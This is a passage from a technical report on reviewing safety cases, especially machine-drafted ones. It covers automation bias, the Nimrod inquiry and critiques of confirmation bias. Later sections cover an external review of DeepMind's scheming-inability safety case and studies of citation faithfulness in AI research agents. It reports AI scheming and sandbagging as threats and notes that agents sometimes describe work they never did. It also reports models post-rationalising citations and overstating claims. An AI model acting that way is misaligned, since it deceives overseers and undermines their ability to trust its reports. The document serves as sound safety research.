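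Huge, dense technical submissions create another risk because they are hard to absorb in full. When a tool checks whether a submission is complete, reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the result without repeating the work. The finding that people defer more when checking is harder supports this part of Stein's argument, although the finding comes from medicine.

Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which experienced doctors who had used AI to look for colon cancer became worse at finding it without AI. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging a safety argument, so the study shows that such a loss can happen but not how quickly it would affect safety reviewers.

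Each reviewer may also assume that someone else has checked the AI's output. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. But the two people in each pair watched the same screen at the same time, and one of them had arithmetic to do. Nuclear reviewers usually work in separate stages and have specific duties, which should make their checks more independent.

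Stein also uses a military case to show how an organisation can weaken human oversight. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after automated systems classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the classifications and traced it to development, training and organisational culture as well as the crews. The operators had far less time than a safety reviewer does, but the training and culture that led them to trust the system were in place long before the shootings.

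On this evidence, automation bias probably affects slow reviews too, but we can't estimate how much. The 11.3 points from the study by Jabbour and colleagues can't be applied to the review of a nuclear licence or an infusion pump.

Stein's analysis is also about AI that helps the reviewer, whereas a hollow safety case may come from a model that the manufacturer used. The manufacturer's own reviewers will often know that a model drafted the safety case and may defer to it for that reason. A regulator's reviewers may not know, in which case they can't be deferring to the model that wrote it, and their mistakes are more likely to come from good presentation or trust in the manufacturer.

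## How does the aim of showing that a system is safe distort the review?

A language model asked to argue that a pump is safe will usually do so, but companies were asking engineers for such arguments long before language models existed. Whoever requests a safety case generally wants to sell the system or keep using it, and so needs the case to conclude that the system is safe. That can influence which hazards the author looks for, which test results go into the document and how hard a reviewer searches for faults. The examples below come from real safety cases, none of which is known to be machine-written.

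### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft's design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

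Rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

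The engineers had listed the fire hazard around the duct, as H73. But BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the review, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reports that Air Commodore George Baber, who led that team, told the inquest that mistakes were made in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

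In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed, even among those who flew and maintained the aircraft.

The hazard list in the home pump example omits free flow, so a reviewer would have to think of it, whereas the Nimrod's reviewers only had to read the reports. Haddon-Cave's explanation is that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a way to document what they thought they already knew.

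Those 30 years did provide evidence, but some of it came from before the aircraft and its use changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF had used its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s, and the fleet was ageing. Citing the early years as proof of safety in 2004 is much like citing TR-097, the alarm test on version 3.8, for a pump that runs version 4.2. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 was also newer evidence against the assumption.

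The review also blames budget cuts, reorganisation, poor supervision and BAE's lack of candour, so we can't tell from the accident how much harm the assumption did by itself. But Haddon-Cave saw the same tendency in military safety cases generally, which argued that the equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and tended to give the customer the desired answer. He similarly warns that authors using GSN must derive the answer from the logic rather than fit the logic to the answer.

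Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", and agreed with two York specialists that they should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". The new name didn't last, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's safety case manual, uses the term "Air System Safety Case" and suggests a top claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation and environment. The proposed wording would at least make authors name the risks, but they may also badly want to conclude that "the risks are controlled".

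### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the task of showing that a system is safe. Her best-known paper on the subject, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, was in circulation by 2011. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies.

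For example, an engineer asked to support the claim that the pump's alarm sounds within 30 seconds will look for alarm tests that the pump passed. If asked instead to find out how a blockage could go unnoticed, the engineer might look at customer complaints and recent software changes, and would be more likely to discover that the test in TR-097 is out of date.

The bias may spread to the reviewer. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people who present it, when they should act as adversaries. In testimony published as MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make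 it safe.

Specialists disagree about how strong this bias is. Hobbs states that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked Rae in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer badly from the same bias. In the list's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread, one participant wrote that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules, and reported seeing no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. This is one person's experience, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both systems equally.

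Peter Wilkinson regulated offshore oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s and later helped set up the Australian regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias and says this bias is why both countries' offshore rules so strongly emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator. Wilkinson also objects that Leveson gives no source for the statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates with safety cases. The two agree that there are few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

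Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the British offshore rules helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. An author who hopes to find nothing wrong may therefore still find problems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the document only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

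Wilkinson's answer depends on a reviewer who challenges the case. QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, did not help because it had not read the reports. The Military Aviation Authority's manual now requires independent assurance from people who are not unduly influenced by commercial interests, colleagues or rank. This addresses the reasons a reviewer might stay silent, but a reviewer free of these pressures could still fail to read the reports.

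Other defenders want the safety case itself to include challenges to its argument, so that authors have to look for doubts as well as support. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, authors record defeaters (specific reasons to doubt the argument) and aim to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They or their reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify using the system.

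The author still chooses which doubts to record, and one who has never thought of free flow will not list it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute modern aircraft accidents to similar omissions, in which the safety requirements did not deal with every hazard. They say that none of the accidents came from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the automatic control system MCAS, where the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

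### Confidence without information

Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without giving them information about whether the system is safe. One test is whether the work would have turned out differently if the system had been dangerous. QinetiQ's signature fails this test, because an adviser who reads none of the reports will sign whatever they contain. BAE's hazard list passes because the word "open" beside H73 was information about safety, and it should have lowered the confidence of anyone who saw it.

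This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A review meeting might confirm that every goal in a GSN diagram leads to a solution and that every section of the template is complete. A dangerous pump could pass both checks, as could a safe one, but the reviewers would probably leave more certain that the pump is safe. Haddon-Cave quotes similar evidence from the earlier Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

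Such work can be worse than none. Without a safety case for the Nimrod, Ministry of Defence officials would at least have known that nobody had finished assessing the fire hazards. According to the Nimrod Review, the handover meetings gave the representatives of the ministry's team and QinetiQ a false sense of security.

### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

AI companies have begun to write safety cases about their own models. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when outsiders examined it using Assurance 2.0.

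DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and enough stealth to match the humans who are best at evading oversight. Based on its tests, DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They read it separately before discussing it, and then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this tactic from Leveson.

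Their most damaging finding concerns the first part. DeepMind reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The safety case labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The premise has almost no evidence behind it, and the label makes it look better supported than it is.

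The reviewers also found counterexamples that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

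DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, one of which was a loss of over $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also both accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could repeat them. But the CrowdStrike outage still refutes the premise as DeepMind stated it, because employees under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm.

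For the second part, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacked these abilities in real use. Among other problems, DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

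Other objections were about scope. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether the claim applied to the language model alone or to the model with tools and long-term memory.

DeepMind had recorded several defeaters to its own argument, as Assurance 2.0 recommends, but had neither measured the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The recorded defeaters were still useful, because the reviewers built on them in a counter-case about human oversight. DeepMind had therefore noticed some of the weaknesses before the reviewers did.

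The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a decision. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. They praised the case for being unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field. People who set out to find faults may overstate them. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper does not test how many objections would hold up after a full reply. The missing support for the premise about employees is the hardest objection to dismiss, since anyone can compare the label with the paragraph under it.

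### What a persuasive case is worth

A persuasive safety case is evidence of safety only if safe systems are more likely than unsafe ones to have one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(safe, given a persuasive case) = P(safe) × a / [P(safe) × a + P(unsafe) × b]

Here *a* is the chance that a safe system comes with a persuasive case, and *b* is the chance that an unsafe system does. The table uses numbers invented for illustration. Of its 1,000 systems, 800 are safe, so before anyone reads the document, the probability that a system is safe is 0.80.

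| | Before drafting tools | With drafting tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a persuasive case if the system is safe (*a*) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a persuasive case if the system is unsafe (*b*) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Safe systems with a persuasive case, out of 800 | 720 | 760 |
| Unsafe systems with a persuasive case, out of 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Probability that a system with a persuasive case is safe | 0.92 | 0.81 |

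Before the tools, a persuasive case should have raised a reviewer's estimate of the probability that the system is safe from 0.80 to 0.92. With the tools, it should raise that estimate only to 0.81, so the case provides almost no evidence of safety. A reviewer who does not notice the change will still put the probability that the system is unsafe at 8% when it is 19%. A regulator that approved every persuasive case would approve 180 unsafe systems instead of 60.

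The value of the document depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which falls from 3 to about 1.06. Better writing does no harm if the ratio stays the same. If the tools raised *a* to 0.95 but left *b* at 0.30, a persuasive case would be slightly stronger evidence than before. The example assumes that the tools help weak cases far more than strong ones. This is plausible because a fluent draft can hide a gap in the evidence. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost about half their value as a signal in a similar way. But nobody has measured either probability for safety cases.

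The calculation also assumes that the reviewer opens none of the evidence and learns only that the case is persuasive. It treats each system as either safe or unsafe, and assumes that the tools don't change the systems themselves. More than 800 of the 1,000 systems might be safe if engineers spent the time they saved on extra testing, and fewer might be if managers used the tools to avoid the thinking that a safety case used to require.

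Such figures would need caution even with better data. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, says there is little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results in practice. The abstract's criticism is that the methods' supporters usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test. The table is another such example. It shows how a persuasive document can lose its value, but it doesn't measure how much value real safety cases have lost. Barrett and colleagues declined to put numbers on their own judgments of DeepMind's tests, partly because the probabilities were so subjective.

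Confirmation bias can reduce the ratio even when no AI is involved. Suppose a safe pump passes an alarm test 90% of the time and an unsafe pump passes 30% of the time, so a single pass is good evidence of safety, with a ratio of 3. Then suppose the manufacturer runs the test up to five times and reports only a passing run. If the runs are independent, an unsafe pump will pass at least once 83% of the time, and a safe pump almost always will. The ratio drops to about 1.2, even though the reported pass is genuine.

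The reviewer's starting belief also matters. Before the drafting tools, if an attempt to make a persuasive case for a system failed, the system had only a 36% chance of being safe, which would alarm most reviewers. A reviewer who started out 99% sure that the system was safe would still be 93% sure after the same failure. The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would have had this effect, making unfinished work look like a paperwork problem.

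### Evidence that an unsafe system would struggle to produce

A reviewer can better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones by using evidence that is much harder to produce for an unsafe system. An expensive safety case does not necessarily provide such evidence. The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but almost all of that work could have been done whether the aircraft was safe or dangerous.

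Suppose an inspector takes a home pump running version 4.2 from the production line, blocks its tube and times the alarm. A safe pump passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, so a safe pump is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If the reviewer has already read a persuasive machine-written case and correctly believes that the chance of safety is 0.81, a pass raises that chance to about 0.98. The inspector chose the pump and watched the only run, so the manufacturer could not pick a favourable result. The calculation assumes that, among unsafe pumps, those with persuasive documents are no more likely to pass than the others.

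A reference to HF-021, the invented study of 48 patients at home, is weak evidence because a language model can write the title whether or not the study took place. The patients' original records would be stronger evidence, especially if the reviewer could telephone the clinics that treated them. Forging the records would take far more work than inventing a title, and honest manufacturers would already have them.

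The alarm test is also weaker than the figure of 0.98 suggests, because it can detect only one kind of danger. If half of the unsafe pumps have a working alarm and are unsafe only because of free flow, those pumps pass the test as often as safe ones do. The pass rate for unsafe pumps is then about 53%, not 10%, and a pass raises the chance of safety from 0.81 to only 0.88. To learn more, the inspector would have to test for free flow, which the manufacturer's hazard list does not mention.

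## Which faults are caught by tracing every claim to its evidence?

An inspector can block one pump's tube and time the alarm, but nobody can repeat every test in a safety case. Opening the documents that the case cites takes much less work. An argument has evidence traceability when a reviewer can follow every claim to an identified source and check the claim against it. In the home pump example, tracing the claims would expose the invented home-use study within minutes, but it would not reveal that free flow is missing from the hazard list.

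Nobody seems to have measured how many faults tracing catches in machine-written safety cases. The error rates below come from web research, medical questions and quizzes, so they apply to safety cases only by analogy. The two designs described later are meant for safety and compliance work, but both are still proposals.

### Six questions about each link

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. The usual list of citations often addresses only the first, and not always reliably. A safety reviewer needs to divide these questions slightly further, because products change between versions and manufacturers choose which results to show.

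| Question | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its number in the manufacturer's register and open the file | Whether the test it describes took place |
| Does it cover the right version and configuration? | Compare version numbers, if both documents record them | Whether an older result still applies after a change |
| Does it say what the author attributes to it? | Find the passage and compare numbers and units | Whether a paraphrase keeps the conditions and exceptions |
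| Does it support the claim, and how strongly? | Flag likely mismatches | Whether the method and sample are good enough for this claim |
| Who produced it? | Read names, dates and signatures | Whether those people were competent and independent |
| What contrary evidence did the author leave out? | Search the files for other results on the same function | Which results matter, and where else to look |

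Looking up a document number is the easiest of these checks to automate, and it is easier for a safety case than for a scientific paper, where a reference has many parts that can be slightly wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references with PubMed, an index of medical research, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The study counted a typo as an error, just like a wrong title, so the rest were not all invented. The paper still treats 49.34% as an upper limit on reliability, because an accurate reference can point to an irrelevant study.

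Finding a test report in the register doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. Agents sometimes describe work they have not done, so if an agent also wrote the test report, the link in the safety case leads only to more generated text. A cautious reviewer would also check the data from the measuring instrument.

Software can easily check the version if the documents record it in a fixed place, but a person has to judge what a mismatch means. The alarm test on version 3.8 is not good evidence for version 4.2, because the developers rewrote the alarm software. If they had changed only the colours on the pump's screen, the test might still have been good evidence.

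How strongly the evidence supports a claim is harder still to check. For example, a report on version 4.2 might show that the alarm sounded within 28 seconds in ten trials, all with the pump running fast. "The alarm sounded within 30 seconds in our trials" would be an accurate summary, but the claim in the diagram is broader because it covers every flow rate. A program that compared the numbers would miss this difference, which matters because the pressure that triggers the alarm takes longer to build up at a slow rate.

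The question about contrary evidence differs from the other five because the reviewer has no link to follow. A manufacturer that runs an alarm test five times, passes once and reports only the pass can still provide a perfect reference to that result. Software could search the laboratory's log for the four failures, but only if the manufacturer keeps a log and hands it over.

### How often sources fail to support the text

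Some of the earlier evidence comes from medical questions. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that compares the statements in a model's answer with the sources cited for them. It checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 questions. The sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. Doctors who assessed the answers separately reached similar results.

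Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, opened the cited web pages, and used another model to compare each page with the text. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

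The scoring was strict, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. The judge failed a citation if the page did not address the point or if the judge was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every earlier sentence that had no citation. Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on one set of research tasks, and a citation quality score of 65% for the best system on another. No single rate applies to safety cases, particularly because Onweller and colleagues did not test systems that cite a company's private files.

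The gap between relevance and support is more informative than any individual rate. A reviewer who opens TR-097, sees the words "blockage alarm test" and reads no further has checked that the report is relevant, but not that it supports the claim. Most of the failures in the study by Onweller and colleagues would have passed that check.

Citations also became less reliable when the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts as the number of sources grew, which would be a serious problem in a safety case with 400 supporting documents. They tested only these two models, though, and both searched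 the open web rather than a controlled set of records.

Some errors enter before the final text, when one agent summarises documents for another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) followed information through three multi-agent research systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences sampled, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Some of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. In one of the systems, about 85% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent, which assembled the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements its inputs did not support.

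Hirsch and colleagues then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and replaced the intermediate notes with passages copied from the sources. Together, these changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5% without making the reports worse. The gain is modest, but it supports linking claims in a safety case directly to the test report rather than to an AI summary of it.

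### Claims that are stronger than their sources

A claim can overstate its evidence even when the citation is real, relevant and partly supportive. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems and searched each report's own sources twice, once for evidence supporting a conclusion and once for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then compared the conclusion with all the evidence found and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5.

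For every system, at least 22% of the conclusions on each of the four question sets were materially overstated (a score of 3 or more). For Gemini Deep Research, 85% to 93% were. One common pattern was to generalize a result from a particular set-up, as in the step from ten alarm trials at a fast flow rate to a claim about every flow rate. Another was to combine several findings into a conclusion that none of the sources had tested. The same happens in any safety case where the argument is that the pump is safe because its alarm, flow control and screen each passed a separate test.

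The scores involve a good deal of judgement. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions by the same rules and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge matched one of them 56% of the time, and that person agreed with 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. Most of the disagreements were by a single point, but they make the exact percentages uncertain.

This is partly because the agents had hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. For Luna, this was typically an extract of under 600 characters, which is unlikely to include a study's limitations. The researchers then gave both agents the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of claims that were materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for Luna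 and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither measure alone had nearly as large an effect. A manufacturer could apply both while drafting a safety case, before anyone reviews it.

Singha Roy and colleagues searched for contrary evidence only in documents the report cited. In the pump example, the same method might find a warning on page 60 of a cited alarm test report, but it would miss a file of complaints about late alarms if the author never cited it.

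### Citations chosen after the answer

People expect a citation to show where a statement came from. But a model may produce the statement from memory, then attach a document that looks suitable. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization". It defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful if the model also relied on the document to produce it.

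The experiment used Command-R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. After the model answered a question, the researchers took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone was no reason to cite that document. But when the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was chosen at random, and in 57% if it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited before. This suggests that the model was partly matching words.

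The 57% applies to planted phrases in one 2024 model, not to ordinary citations. Some of the relevant documents may also have contained genuine support that the model had overlooked. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test with an added control and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. That training did not make the agents' citations more faithful, and one agent's became slightly less faithful.

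In a safety case, whether a source supports the claim matters much more than how the model found it. If TR-114 shows that version 4.2 keeps within 5% of the programmed rate, it supports the claim equally well whether the model read it before or after reaching that conclusion. But a model that starts with the conclusion and then looks for a matching document can easily miss one that contradicts it, like the engineer in Leveson's criticism who looks only for tests that the pump passed. A citation found after the conclusion is therefore a reason to search for contrary evidence, but not to reject the claim.

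An agent's log can help, but it records what influenced an output, which may not be what supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. They also found that few of the systems they reviewed were reported to have any protection against changes to the log. A reviewer who relies on a manufacturer's log should therefore ask who could have edited it.

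### A safety item that carries its own sources

Engineers could record the links between claims and evidence while drafting, instead of tracing them after the document is finished. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose this for medical devices. Their design is built from "source-linked safety items". Each item is a single statement that a model has suggested, stored with the information an expert needs to judge it. An item has 11 fields, which they illustrate with an infusion pump whose alarm software has changed.

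The example has an identifier (HS-1), a type ("hazardous situation") and a link to the part of the device it concerns (blockage detection). Its source field lists a software requirement for alarm timing, an entry from an earlier failure analysis, a test of alarm delay and a complaint about a late response to an alarm. The model's statement is that a delayed alarm may leave a patient without enough medicine or timely help. A separate field gives the reason for suspecting this: the new detection threshold may delay the alarm when the flow is slow.

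Another field lists assumptions. HS-1 assumes that clinical staff rely on the alarm as their main sign of a blockage. The pump in the home example has no clinical staff nearby, so an engineer who copied HS-1 into that pump's safety case would see at once that this assumption had to change. The engineer might have missed the assumption in an ordinary paragraph.

Before an expert sees the item, software checks it for duplicates, inconsistencies, formatting faults and weak support. It may also compare the output of several models or generate reasons to doubt the statement. Any problems go into a field for uncertainty flags. HS-1 has two flags because the sources for slow flow rates need checking and the item may duplicate an existing hazard. Gangopadhyay and colleagues say that these checks direct the expert's attention but cannot prove an item correct.

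The expert must inspect the sources and then accept, reject, edit, merge or split the item. The last three fields record this decision, a short justification and any later changes. In the example, the expert merges HS-1 with an existing entry on blockages because the new alarm timing adds a cause to that entry. The record would give a later reviewer more than a signature, but an expert could still write a plausible justification without opening the sources.

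The change history may be the most valuable part for a case like the home pump. When developers change a software requirement, the system is supposed to find every linked hazard, control and test result and send them back to an expert. If the pump's manufacturer had used such a system when it rewrote the alarm software, TR-097 should have come up for review long before anyone cited it for version 4.2.

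Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not tested the design. They plan to build it in a project called MedSafe, and they propose comparing it with two models, one given only a prompt and one that can also search the files. They would judge it useful only if it reduced unsupported claims and experts' effort, not if it merely listed more hazards.

### Argument graphs that reject missing evidence

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a stricter check between the model and the official record. The design is meant for decisions that need a formal justification, such as whether someone is eligible for a public benefit, but it borrows its structure from safety cases. It represents claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, reasoning steps and uncertainties as separate elements in a graph.

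The system begins by organising the facts of the case and retrieving documents from approved collections. A language model drafts the argument in a fixed format and must give each claim the identifier of a retrieved document. A conventional program, which always gives the same result for the same input, then applies five rules:

- Every claim has at least one item of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
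- Every item of evidence comes from an authorised type of source.
- Every claim or procedural step that the policy requires is present.
- No claims directly contradict each other, unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
- Every machine-written element has a record of the model, the prompt, the documents retrieved and any human edits.

If the draft breaks a rule, the program reports the violation, and the model or a person fixes and resubmits it. Once the draft passes, the system stores the argument with a provenance record, which shows how the argument was produced. The record follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, so an auditor can trace a claim back to the model that drafted it and the person who approved it.

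Moghaddam offers worked examples and an argument based on the design, but no experiment. Moghaddam claims that unsupported claims cannot enter the record, which is true only in the narrow sense that every claim must link to an authorised document. The rules don't check whether the document supports the claim, so an unrelated invoice would satisfy the evidence rule if invoices were an authorised type of source.

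The repair step could even add bad links. A model prompted to support a claim it has already written may look for any document that fits, which is how post-rationalised citations arise. It would be better for the model to label the claim as an assumption, which the design allows. How often it would do so is unknown, but a developer could find out fairly easily by removing a needed document from the collection and counting how often the model labels the claim as an assumption instead of citing another document.

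### When the structured claim is not the original claim

Both designs turn prose into a structured form that software can process. Checking a structured claim is useful only if the claim still means the same as the original. In Bloomfield's trial, Gemini Pro reduced each of 285 real claims to a subject, a verb and an object. The reduced version matched the original directly for 101 claims, kept the meaning with small differences for 148, and lost or changed the meaning for 36.

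Qualifiers were especially likely to be dropped. One claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations", and another, about "internal and external" abnormal conditions, lost the distinction between the two. A reviewer could then find good evidence about internal conditions and mark the claim as supported without learning that the original also covered external ones.

Bloomfield also had the model translate the structured claims back into English so they could be compared with the originals. This exposed large losses well, but it can miss an error from the original conversion. Bloomfield's example is "Threat assessment by system architecture", a phrase with no verb, so the model has to supply one. If it wrongly chose "is adequate" instead of "is performed", it would turn a statement that somebody did an assessment into a claim that the assessment was good enough. The translation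 back into English would repeat "is adequate", and the check could appear to succeed because the original has no verb to compare it with.

The trial used an early 2025 model and a very simple logical form, and Bloomfield recommends richer forms and stricter instructions. A system could also keep the original sentence beside the structured one, so that reviewers can compare the evidence with what the engineer wrote. Bloomfield adds that a claim that is difficult to convert may be too complicated or too vague.

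### Tracing the home pump's evidence

The following audit applies the questions about existence, version, content and support to every document in the pump diagram. It assumes that issue 3 of the hazard list is current.

| Document | Exists? | Right version? | Says what the diagram implies? | Supports its claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-114, flow accuracy test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TR-097, blockage alarm test | Yes | No, version 3.8 | Only for version 3.8 | No |
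| HF-021, home-use study | No | – | – | No |
| US-008, user survey | Yes | Not relevant | No, it covers deliveries and the helpline | No |
| Hazard list, issue 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, it names the three hazards | Not evidence; it sets the context |

The three faults need different amounts of work to find. A search of the document register reveals the problem with HF-021. The cover of TR-097 gives the wrong version, although an engineer has to confirm that the alarm software has changed. Somebody has to read US-008, because its title, "Home user survey report", sounds suitable for a claim about patients at home. The diagram doesn't show who produced the documents, so a reviewer would have to look inside them to find out. The reviewer would also have to ask for any failed tests or complaints.

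Moghaddam's five rules would probably catch only one of these faults. HF-021 could not come from a search of the real files, so the program would reject it. TR-097 is an authorised type of document, so it would pass unless somebody had written a rule about versions. US-008 would pass too. After the program removed HF-021, the claim that patients can program the pump correctly would still have US-008 as its one required item of evidence, so it would enter the record with no real support.

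Tracing claims to evidence misses free flow because the argument has no link about it to check. The hazard list exists and is current, and the diagram reports it accurately. The manufacturer could correct everything in the table by repeating the alarm test on version 4.2, running a real study of patients at home and deleting the survey. Every link would then be sound, but the pump could still release medicine uncontrollably from a high shelf.

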